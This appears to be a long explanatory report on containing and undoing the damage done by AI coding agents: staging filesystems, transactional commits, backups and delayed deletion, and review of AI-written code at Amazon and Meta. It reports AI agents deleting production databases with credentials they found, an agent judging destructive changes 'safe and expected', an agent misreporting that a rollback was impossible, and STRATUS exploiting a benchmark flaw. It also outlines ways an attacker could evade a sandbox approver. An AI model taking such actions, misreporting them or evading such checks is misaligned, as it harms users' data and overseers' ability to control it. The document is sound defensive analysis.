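Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in 8 when using YoloFS. In the other 3, it saw the changes but accepted them, leaving the user to catch them before the commit. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were nearly equal. The test program accepted every request, so these figures don't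 measure how well people would have answered.

In the Caper researchers' test on YoloFS-Ext, the agent reversed at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Only 3 of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. The researchers conclude that something other than the agent should decide whether to keep the changes, and should do so before they are committed. The agent that proposed a command may well treat its effects as part of the job. Caper instead has a separate model judge them.

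YoloFS also caused slightly more harm on SABER than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the two runs used different harnesses. The researchers explain the higher figure by noting that nobody can recall a password once it has been sent. They tested a re-created YoloFS that had the change summaries and undo commands but not the user's permission decisions or final review, and they counted harm that was still waiting for that review. The result therefore shows how well an agent checks itself, and the complete system could do better if users read what they commit.

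### Checking a whole task

Harm can also build up over several steps that each look reasonable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is normal for the job, but the key may end up in the message.

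Their system, Cordon, groups all the steps of a task into a "semantic transaction". It makes file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent's later steps read from. It holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox until the transaction commits, as Gray proposed for the cash dispenser. Cordon also records which earlier results each result came from. In the example, it can trace the key from the logs to the summary to the Slack message, even if the summary no longer contains the exact text of the key.

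Cordon commits a transaction T only under three conditions:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon checks an agent's changes against the user's current intent, the authority given to the agent and the organisation's policy. At that point, outgoing actions must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse file writes and deletions. Cordon's rules forbid, for example, sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination. They can also stop a task that would delete more files than a set limit.

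Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The test favoured Cordon, because the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that its rules cover. The workflows were also all dangerous, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 45 too. On harmless work from parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

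Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, which replayed five scripted failures without calling a model. It is this fast because Cordon only has to discard changes that never reached the real files. Running the faulty step, rolling back and checking that work could continue took 179 milliseconds in total, and work could continue after every trial. Two ordinary Git commands for restoring files took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command removed the differences caused by untracked files, but work still couldn't continue in 3 of the 15 trials because Git had not restored changed file permissions.

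### The four transaction properties

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) try to apply all four database properties to agents. They define an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps that an agent takes to accomplish a task. Each step consists of the context the model receives, the action it takes and the resulting feedback. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves all invariants, which are rules that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

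Changes to staged files are **atomic**, meaning they take effect together or not at all, but the systems group them differently. Caper groups them by command, so blocking the fifth command leaves the effects of the first four in place. YoloFS groups them by user session, and Cordon by task. Before committing, Cordon writes a list of the planned changes so that it can finish or reverse the commit after a crash. Outgoing actions are not atomic. If Cordon releases two messages and the second fails, it can't take back the first.

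Another gap is the state of running programs. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), restoring files but not the memory of running programs makes the two inconsistent, since a program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. Caper restores only files. In *DeltaBox*'s comparison, a Docker snapshot with a restart also loses the state of running programs.

**Consistency** is the hardest property to transfer from databases to agents. A database can check that no balance falls below zero, and Cordon can count deleted files, but no such rule determines whether the result is what the user asked for. Sun and colleagues estimate this partly from a small model's confidence in the agent's code, calculated as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the code's tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence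 of about 0.71. The system compares the confidence with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the difference is small, the evidence probably doesn't support the code, and the agent tries again.

With Qwen3.5, this system scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code. With GLM-5.2, its lead was only 3.2 percentage points. The tasks measure whether an analysis is correct. The method can't detect that a user didn't want a deletion. Sun and colleagues did not test the system on production software.

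**Isolation** is easy to provide while agents work but difficult when they commit. Keeping records locked for as long as an agent works may be impractical, so these systems give each agent a separate copy. Suppose one agent adds a required argument to a function while another writes code that calls the function the old way. Each agent's code passes its tests in its own copy, but the program breaks once both have committed. YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other tools. Sun and colleagues propose merging agents' work as in Git, but they tested only isolating an agent from its own failed attempts. When they let failed attempts affect later steps, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

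**Durability** needs the least adaptation, because committed changes are ordinary files on disk. YoloFS also keeps its journal and staged files on disk, so a session survives a crash even if the user hasn't yet decided what to commit. Cordon gives each outgoing action an identifying key so that it doesn't send the action twice after a restart. If it can't determine how far an action got, it records the case for a person to resolve.

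### Where staging stops working

Staging can't hold back an effect that has already left the copy. In the PocketOS incident, Caper's container would have kept the deletion request from reaching Railway, and its report would have shown the attempted connection. But Caper would also block a deployment the user wanted, because it runs an approved command only once, with the network off. It can allow downloads from chosen sites because the downloaded data stays in the container. The researchers suggest adding a proxy that records each outgoing request and returns a placeholder response.

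Cordon's outbox can hold a real request and release it later. This works for a Slack message but less well for a request to create a server, because the agent may need the server's address before it can continue. Cordon also needs a description of each tool's effects. If a tool can't provide one, Cordon either rejects the tool or records that its actions fell outside Cordon's protection.

A command may also behave differently in production than in the copy. A migration that takes a moment on a test database with a hundred rows might lock a live table with a hundred million. Caper observes a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that effects can depend on time, chance or the environment. An attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm there, or that delays its damage. The attacker could also spread the harm over several innocent-looking commands, or plant text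 in a file so that it reaches the approver through the report. Neither of the researchers' task sets includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

Caper checks only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the harness, so, like auto mode, it does not check edits inside the project. If an edit plants harmful code, Caper can observe the effect when a later command runs that code, but it never examines an edit that does the damage itself, such as one that overwrites a settings file.

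Even a complete and accurate list of effects doesn't show what the user wanted. In one of the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage under YoloFS, an installation script replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults. The agent read the new contents and judged them "safe and expected for a dependency installation", which would be true for some projects.

YoloFS-Ext mostly avoids such cases. It excludes 39 candidate tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the request had asked for the files to be moved. In a check of the remaining tasks, two models judged every one correctly when given the tools' full code and all the file changes. Caper's low harm rate on this set therefore shows that an approver does well when the effects are visible and the right answer is clear.

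The approver's ability still matters. With a weaker model as approver, the report reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it. For a request such as "cancel my stale job", a trial run could show which job disappeared but not necessarily whose it was. Because Caper deletes the snapshot as soon as the approver allows a command, it can't reverse a mistaken approval.

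## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

After a mistaken approval, the team has to repair the real system. Whether the team can do this depends on what the agent did and which copies and records already existed.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is **reversible** if the team can restore the earlier state exactly. An edit to a file under version control is reversible as long as someone committed the earlier version.

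An effect is **compensable** if a new action can offset most of it. If an agent creates a cloud server, the team can delete it but still pays for the hours it ran. A shop can refund a payment, but the customer has been without the money in the meantime.

An effect is **irreversible** if neither remedy exists, as with a database deleted without a backup or a password posted on a public website. The team can disable a leaked password, but it can't retrieve whatever someone has already copied with it. Creating a new password also may not disable the old one. Datta (2026) warns of this in *Railway's security incident*, which advises customers of the database company Prisma whose passwords an intruder may have read in October 2026. If they create a new connection string, which contains a new password, the old one still works.

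Compensation also requires knowing whether the original action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults for testing how agents recover, gives an example in which a payment service charges a card but its reply is lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent sends the payment again, the customer may pay twice, and if it issues a refund, it may refund a charge that never happened. The agent should first check with the service whether the charge went through, or repeat the request with the same idempotency key.

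Whether an action can be undone can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a storage volume is reversible if the hosting company keeps the volume for two days, but not if it wipes the only copy immediately. A commit is easy to undo until the agent pushes it to a shared repository, where colleagues and other programs may read it. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that records how far it can undo each kind of action. The harness can undo file writes because it saves the old contents first, but it lists a Git push and a web request as impossible to undo.

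A task is only as reversible as its least reversible step. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn this into a score. A person assigns each tool a value between 0 (irreversible) and 1 (fully reversible), with a deduction for losses such as a cancellation fee. The score of a sequence π is the lowest score φ(u) of any step u in it:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

If one step scores 1 and another scores 0.7 because of a fee, the sequence scores 0.7. POLAR refuses anything below 0.80, so it would block this sequence. In simulated customer-service work with six models, its refusals raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Stronger models often did worse with it. Refusing everything that can't be undone therefore blocks useful work, at least in customer service. The test did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

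Most research on undoing agents' work concerns the agent itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, distinguishes three levels of rollback. Rollback of internal state removes, say, a false entry from the agent's memory. Rollback of a workflow returns a half-finished task to an earlier step. Rollback of external effects reverses what the agent did to other systems, which is what a team needs after losing a production database. The survey counted rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it classified, and rollback of external effects was the rarest. The collection is not presented as a full census, and these figures indicate what researchers have worked on, not what products can do.

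### What a session checkpoint restores

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. With the `/rewind` command, the user picks an earlier message and restores the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. According to Anthropic, a checkpoint covers fewer changes than a user might expect:

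| Change made during the session | Does rewinding restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|
| Edit by the main agent with the harness's file-editing tools | Yes |
| File changed, moved or deleted by a shell command | No |
| Edit by a subagent | Usually not |
| Edit by a person or by another session | Normally not, unless this session edited the same file |
| Edit to a file that is a symbolic or hard link (a pointer to a file, or a second name for one) | No; Claude Code skips the file and displays a warning |

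The checkpoint does not cover databases or remote services. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limitation for shell commands in agents that developers build with the company's software. Checkpoints in CodeBuddy Code, another coding tool, also leave out files that shell commands have deleted or moved, according to WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*.

Suppose an agent edits the code of an account page, deletes an old data file with `rm`, and runs a migration that renames a database column. The user dislikes the result and rewinds to a checkpoint. The page's code returns to its earlier version, but the data file is still missing, and the restored code uses a column name that no longer exists. Git can restore the data file if someone had committed it. Restoring the column name requires a reverse migration or a database backup. Anthropic tells users to keep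 using version control alongside checkpoints.

Checkpoints can reverse the project edits that auto mode allows without review. But if auto mode wrongly allows a shell command, a checkpoint can't undo the damage.

### What a database backup restores

A snapshot records a database at a fixed moment. If a company takes one at 2 a.m. and an agent corrupts the orders table at 4.10 p.m., restoring the snapshot loses more than 14 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery avoids most of this loss by also archiving the database's log of changes, so the company can restore the snapshot and then replay the log up to 4.09 p.m.

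Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, offers both for Postgres, a widely used database program. When a customer restores a volume backup, Railway prepares a new volume from it, switches to that volume only after the customer confirms, and keeps the old one. Restoring an old backup also removes every newer one, so a customer who picks the wrong date may lose a better copy. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (September 2026) announced early access to point-in-time recovery for MySQL, another database program.

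Both methods return the whole database to an earlier moment, so they also discard legitimate changes made after it. If the company discovers the corrupted orders three days later, restoring the database would erase three days of sales records. It is usually safer to restore into a separate copy and use it to repair only the damaged rows.

Teams need to undo an agent's actions less often if they separate development from production, as Replit began doing automatically after its agent deleted a customer's data. An agent working on a test database can ruin only data that the team can recreate. But the separation has to cover credentials too. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that could delete the production volume.

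### Undoing repairs to a live system

When a service fails, engineers often try several repairs, and a bad one can make the failure worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that repairs failed services on Kubernetes. One agent detects the failure, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses attempts that don't help.

STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

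μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and L the number of machines out of action. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the earlier state of the affected component on top of a stack.
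3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If the system is still running and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent works down the stack from the top, restoring each component.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty version of the program raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15. The undo agent has to reverse the most recent change first. If the repair agent has changed the same component twice, restoring the states in their original order would leave the first change in place.

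Each attempt therefore either leaves the severity no higher than before or is undone, so a series of attempts can't raise it above its initial value. This holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the system during the attempt. STRATUS rejects actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and its interactions with outside services.

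The rule also protects only what the severity score measures. If deleting old customer records freed space on a full disk and cleared an alert, the score would fall, and STRATUS would keep the deletion unless its filters had already blocked the command. Customers may notice when an attempt temporarily makes the problem worse, even if STRATUS later reverses it.

The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates failures in cloud services. The full system solved nine, and the best competing agent solved six. Removing parts of STRATUS shows how much the undo contributed:

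| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped STRATUS little unless it first undid the failed attempt. Abdelwahab of Railway similarly wrote after the PocketOS incident that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse.

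On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it exploited a flaw in the simulation that made the fault disappear when the affected program restarted. A wrong setting or a broken disk would have remained after the restart. A newer model than GPT-4o might also find the right repair sooner and need the undo less. Evidence from real companies is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found only one study of agent applications in production.

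### Restoring the agent's context along with its files

After a rollback, the agent's conversation may no longer match the system it is working on. If the harness restores only the files, the conversation still contains results from work that no longer exists, and the agent may try to build on that work. If the harness restores only the conversation, the agent assumes its files are in their earlier state, even though they still contain its later changes.

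*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and the contents of its project folder before each decision the model makes. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were malformed on purpose and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files. When the agent continued from that point, it created new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. When it started over, it recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind,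 the agent returned to the moment just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

The researchers built 82 long engineering tasks and ran them with GPT-5.4. They also removed each part of AgentRewind in turn:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
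| Without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all. Claude Code's menu lets users do something similar by restoring only the conversation. This can be useful when the code is good but the discussion has gone wrong. After a failed attempt, it is usually better to restore both the code and the conversation.

These tasks suited AgentRewind in that the test program reported the first requirement the agent had failed each time it submitted its work. In ordinary work, an agent may not learn that anything is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only the project folder, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services.

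The note can mislead the agent if it describes something the rollback has removed. After a rollback, "the library is installed" may be false, while "this setting overwrites malformed files" is still true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps lessons about how the environment behaves but leaves out claims about its current state. A separate model periodically reviews the agent's progress, so the system doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is stuck. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

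### Recovery point and recovery time in the PocketOS case

Engineers judge a backup by two measures. The recovery point is the age of the last usable copy when the data is lost, and so determines how much work disappears. The recovery time is how long the service takes to work again. For PocketOS, which lost its database on Friday, 24 April 2026, both values depended heavily on which copy it used:

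| Way of recovering | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| The backup that PocketOS could reach itself | About three months | Within about 30 hours |
| Railway's recovery of the deleted data | Close to zero, since Railway says all the data came back | About three days |
| Cancelling a delayed deletion, had the API offered it | Zero | Probably minutes, if someone noticed in time |

Waiting for the complete data would have left car-rental firms without a booking system until Monday. But restoring the old backup first means that somebody must later merge the recovered data with any bookings entered over the weekend, which exist only in the restored database.

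PocketOS also couldn't have counted on Railway to recover its data. Another customer had asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, the web page for managing projects. Railway's off-site copies were meant for disasters such as a fire in a data centre. A team should therefore count as backups only the copies it knows it can restore.

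### Backups, delayed deletion and rehearsed restores

The first requirement is a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete, since PocketOS lost access to both its data and its backups through a single request. A team can store copies in a separate account and give the production system a credential that can add copies but not remove them. The agent must not be able to find the password for that account, and it shouldn't be able to turn off the backup schedule or shorten the retention period.

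Delayed deletion protects the original data as well. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab explains that when a request arrives, a program calculates when deletion is due and marks the volume accordingly. The customer can cancel until then. The delay has to last longer than the time when nobody is watching. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, possibly before anyone notices. The agent also must not be able to use its token to skip the delay.

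Delayed deletion does not cover every way of deleting data. In May 2026, a Railway customer lost all the tables of a live business to an accidental `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, a command run inside the database itself. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The reply was that the volume was intact and Railway could not reverse individual database commands. Only a backup the customer had set up would have helped. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent ran the command, but an agent with database access could do the same. Teams therefore need point-in-time recovery or frequent backups in addition to delayed deletion.

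Finally, a team has to rehearse the restore. Once it has, it doesn't need to rely on the agent to say whether a rollback is possible. In the Replit incident, by the user's account, the agent was wrong about this. A rehearsal also lets the team measure the recovery point and recovery time, and find backups that are empty, out of date or locked behind a missing password. Railway can restore a volume backup only into the project and environment it came from, so practising with a production backup means working on production. A team can avoid this by exporting the data, loading it into a separate database and checking that the application runs on it.

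## What checks AI-written code before and after release?

Backups and delayed deletion deal with the damage an agent does while it is working. The code it writes can do damage much later, when customers are using it. For example, an agent that adds a telephone number to an online shop's account page might write code that passes every test but shows some customers somebody else's number. Software teams had checks for such faults long before they had agents, but they planned those checks for the amount of code that people can write.

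### The checks between a change and its users

In a well-equipped company, the new account page would meet these checks in roughly this order:

1. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might save a number and check that the page displays it.
2. Static analysis scans the code without running it, looking for known kinds of mistake, such as a database query that includes text exactly as a customer typed it.
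3. A colleague or a model reviews the pull request (the proposed change) and approves it or sends it back.
4. A merge rule in the shared repository blocks the change until the tests have passed and somebody other than the author has approved it.
5. A canary release sends a small share of traffic, say 1%, to the new version. The release system widens the share only if the measurements stay normal.
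6. A feature flag is a setting that turns the new code on or off while the program is running. The team can release the page with the flag off, turn it on for staff first, and turn it off again in seconds.
7. Automatic rollback returns all traffic to the old version when errors pass a threshold, without waiting for an engineer.

Tests, static analysis and review can stop only the faults that a person or program recognises in the code. Canary releases, feature flags and rollback limit how many customers the remaining faults reach.

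Merge rules need rewriting once agents have their own accounts. If an agent commits under the developer's name, the developer is the author and a colleague has to approve the change. But if the agent commits under its own name, the repository may count the developer who assigned the task as an independent reviewer, so the change can go live without a second person seeing it. Two agents with separate accounts could also approve each other's work. A rule meant to guarantee review by a second person should therefore count whoever started the session as an author and specify whether a model's approval is enough.

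### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, though AI accounts for only part of it. When developers were compared with colleagues in the same month, the rise attributed to AI was about 1.46 times.

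The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to models:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
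| At least one review by a model | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |

Silent approvals, in which a person accepts the change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

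Coarse measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. The revert share can fall even while the team reverses more changes than before. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. At those rates, a team that used to make 1,000 pull requests a month, including 20 reverts, would make 1,800, including 28 reverts. Its revert share would fall from 2.0% to about 1.6%, although its engineers would undo eight more changes each month.

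In the study, pull requests with the company's AI label were 5.9 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that developers seldom used AI, or seldom applied the label, when they undid a change. This figure does not measure how often developers undid AI-written changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar build-up across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

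| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the decline by the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and launching the product. They express how well code can replace this work as an elasticity of substitution, and estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for code C and human effort H, gives the output Y as

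Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) also starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. With unlimited code and the same human effort, output never exceeds 1.26. The actual estimates come from several stages in a row, each with the same kind of limit.

Some of the gap may arise simply because a team that publishes once a month can put more into each release. If the averages held within a single project, each release would contain about 1.9 times as many pull requests as before. When such a release fails, engineers have more changes to examine, and withdrawing it also removes more good work. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of software quality, and their data mostly cover public projects, so they can't say whether the extra code was worse.

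### Why the findings on stability disagree

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams every year. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use is now associated with faster delivery, unlike the year before, but still with more instability, meaning releases that fail or need repair. Google Cloud (2025) explains that a higher volume of changes exposes weaknesses in teams that lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback.

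Newer figures are alarming but hard to use. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, cites a 2026 DORA report on return on investment as showing that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. These figures can't both describe the same teams over the same months, because the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, and every other study finds it rising. The post also cites a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, but this is a value in the report's financial model and may be an assumption. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that the median time a pull request spends in review rose 441%, based on records of 22,000 developers. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it has an interest in such findings.

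He and colleagues found no such deterioration at their company. The results differ partly because DORA's estimates, as RedMonk (2025) quotes them, concern what people with higher AI use "will report" about instability, whereas He and colleagues counted reverts in the company's records. If monthly changes double from 100 to 200 and 5% still fail, an engineer repairs ten failures a month instead of five, and may well report that things have become less stable even though the failure rate hasn't changed. A revert count also misses faults that somebody fixed with a new change and faults that nobody has found yet.

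Studies also differ in whose changes they examine. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. On public projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all the agents it studied merged faster on average than people's. A lack of review may be one reason, since a change that nobody examines can merge within minutes. In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI tool had produced together received no review or comment from anybody else. Developers may also give agents easier tasks, which is the explanation *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* gives for why Codex's pull requests merged fastest.

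*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds that AI-written pull requests were typically less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it probably reflects how a few prolific contributors work. Similarly, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most for whether a project merged the work, for people and agents alike.

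None of these studies reports how often AI-written changes were later reverted compared with human-written changes of the same difficulty, which is the figure a team would most like to have. The available evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality at one well-funded company, but not a slow decline there, and it doesn't apply to teams with weaker tests.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four highest-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers reportedly needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, a rule the Financial Times traced to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated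 code* notes that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the new requirement was a separate approval for work done with AI.

In its published reply, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools and says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. According to Amazon, only one incident involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) covers both the reported rule and the denial in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Treadwell's email may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or the newspaper may have misread the email, but the public statements don't settle the matter.

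An Amazon engineer made a mistake by following an AI tool's bad advice, and Amazon's systems lacked a limit that would have stopped the mistake from spreading as far as it did. Both contributed, so Amazon is not entirely consistent when it emphasises the missing limit and says the cause was unrelated to AI.

Several outlets reported on internal documents that describe a broader measure. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the measure covered roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments, for 90 days and was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes to them. NDTV reported that engineers also had to document changes before deploying them.

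A rule based on the system being changed is easier to enforce than a rule based on AI use. Release software can detect whether a change affects payments, but it can detect that an engineer consulted an AI tool only if somebody records it. An approval rule for AI-written code would also have missed the one incident that Amazon links to AI, in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice but the tool wrote no code. Senior engineers are few and short of time. If most changes soon involve AI, as they did at He and colleagues' company, a sign-off rule for AI use would send those changes to them, and their approvals may turn silent too. Senior sign-off makes the most sense for a short list of systems where an outage is expensive.

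### Meta's RADAR

Code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. A shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves and merges some of the lowest-risk changes without a human reviewer.

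Its central component is a risk score. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. A threshold of P20 admits only the safest 20%. The threshold depends on where the change comes from:

| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, rule-based transformation of many files | None | Staff approve the transformation once, in advance |
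| An AI bot without an established record | P20 | A model reviews every change |
| A trusted runbook (a stored prompt for one kind of task) | P50 | A model reviews every change; the runbook has a clean record and a daily limit |
| A person | P5 | A model reviews every change; the author meets conditions on role and experience |

People face a stricter threshold than bots, probably because a runbook does the same narrow job thousands of times and builds up a record, whereas a person might change anything.

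Suppose a runbook tells an agent to delete code that no program uses any more. RADAR handles one of its changes as follows:

1. It checks the runbook's last 60 days. One production incident disqualifies the runbook, and so does a high rate of reverts or of rejections by people. The runbook must also have merged enough changes for the record to mean something.
2. It excludes certain code altogether, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules.
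3. It compares the change's risk score with the threshold.
4. A language model reads the change and sorts each part into safe categories, such as removing dead code or improving documentation, or risky ones, such as a security weakness or a logic error. It accepts only if everything is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

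If any check fails, the change goes to a human reviewer. Different parts of Meta can adjust the settings, and one has loosened the threshold for bots so much that the outcome in effect depends only on the model's review.

RADAR has two levels of approval for changes that people write. The first lets the author merge immediately, and a colleague reviews the change afterwards. The second has stricter criteria but requires no later review.

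RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed were a third as likely as others to be reverted and one fiftieth as likely to cause a production incident. RADAR selects safe changes to review, so these ratios don't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues give an example of the risk score's accuracy in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 100,000 changes caused incidents, the riskiest 10,000 would include 60 of them and the other 90,000 would include 40. Even before any review, the incident rate in the larger group would be about one thirteenth of the rate in the smaller one.

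A fair test would randomly assign changes that qualify for RADAR to a human reviewer or to the model, but Meta has not published one. The closest evidence is a footnote that seems to say experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is useful evidence, but the experts knew the outcome and work for the company that built the system.

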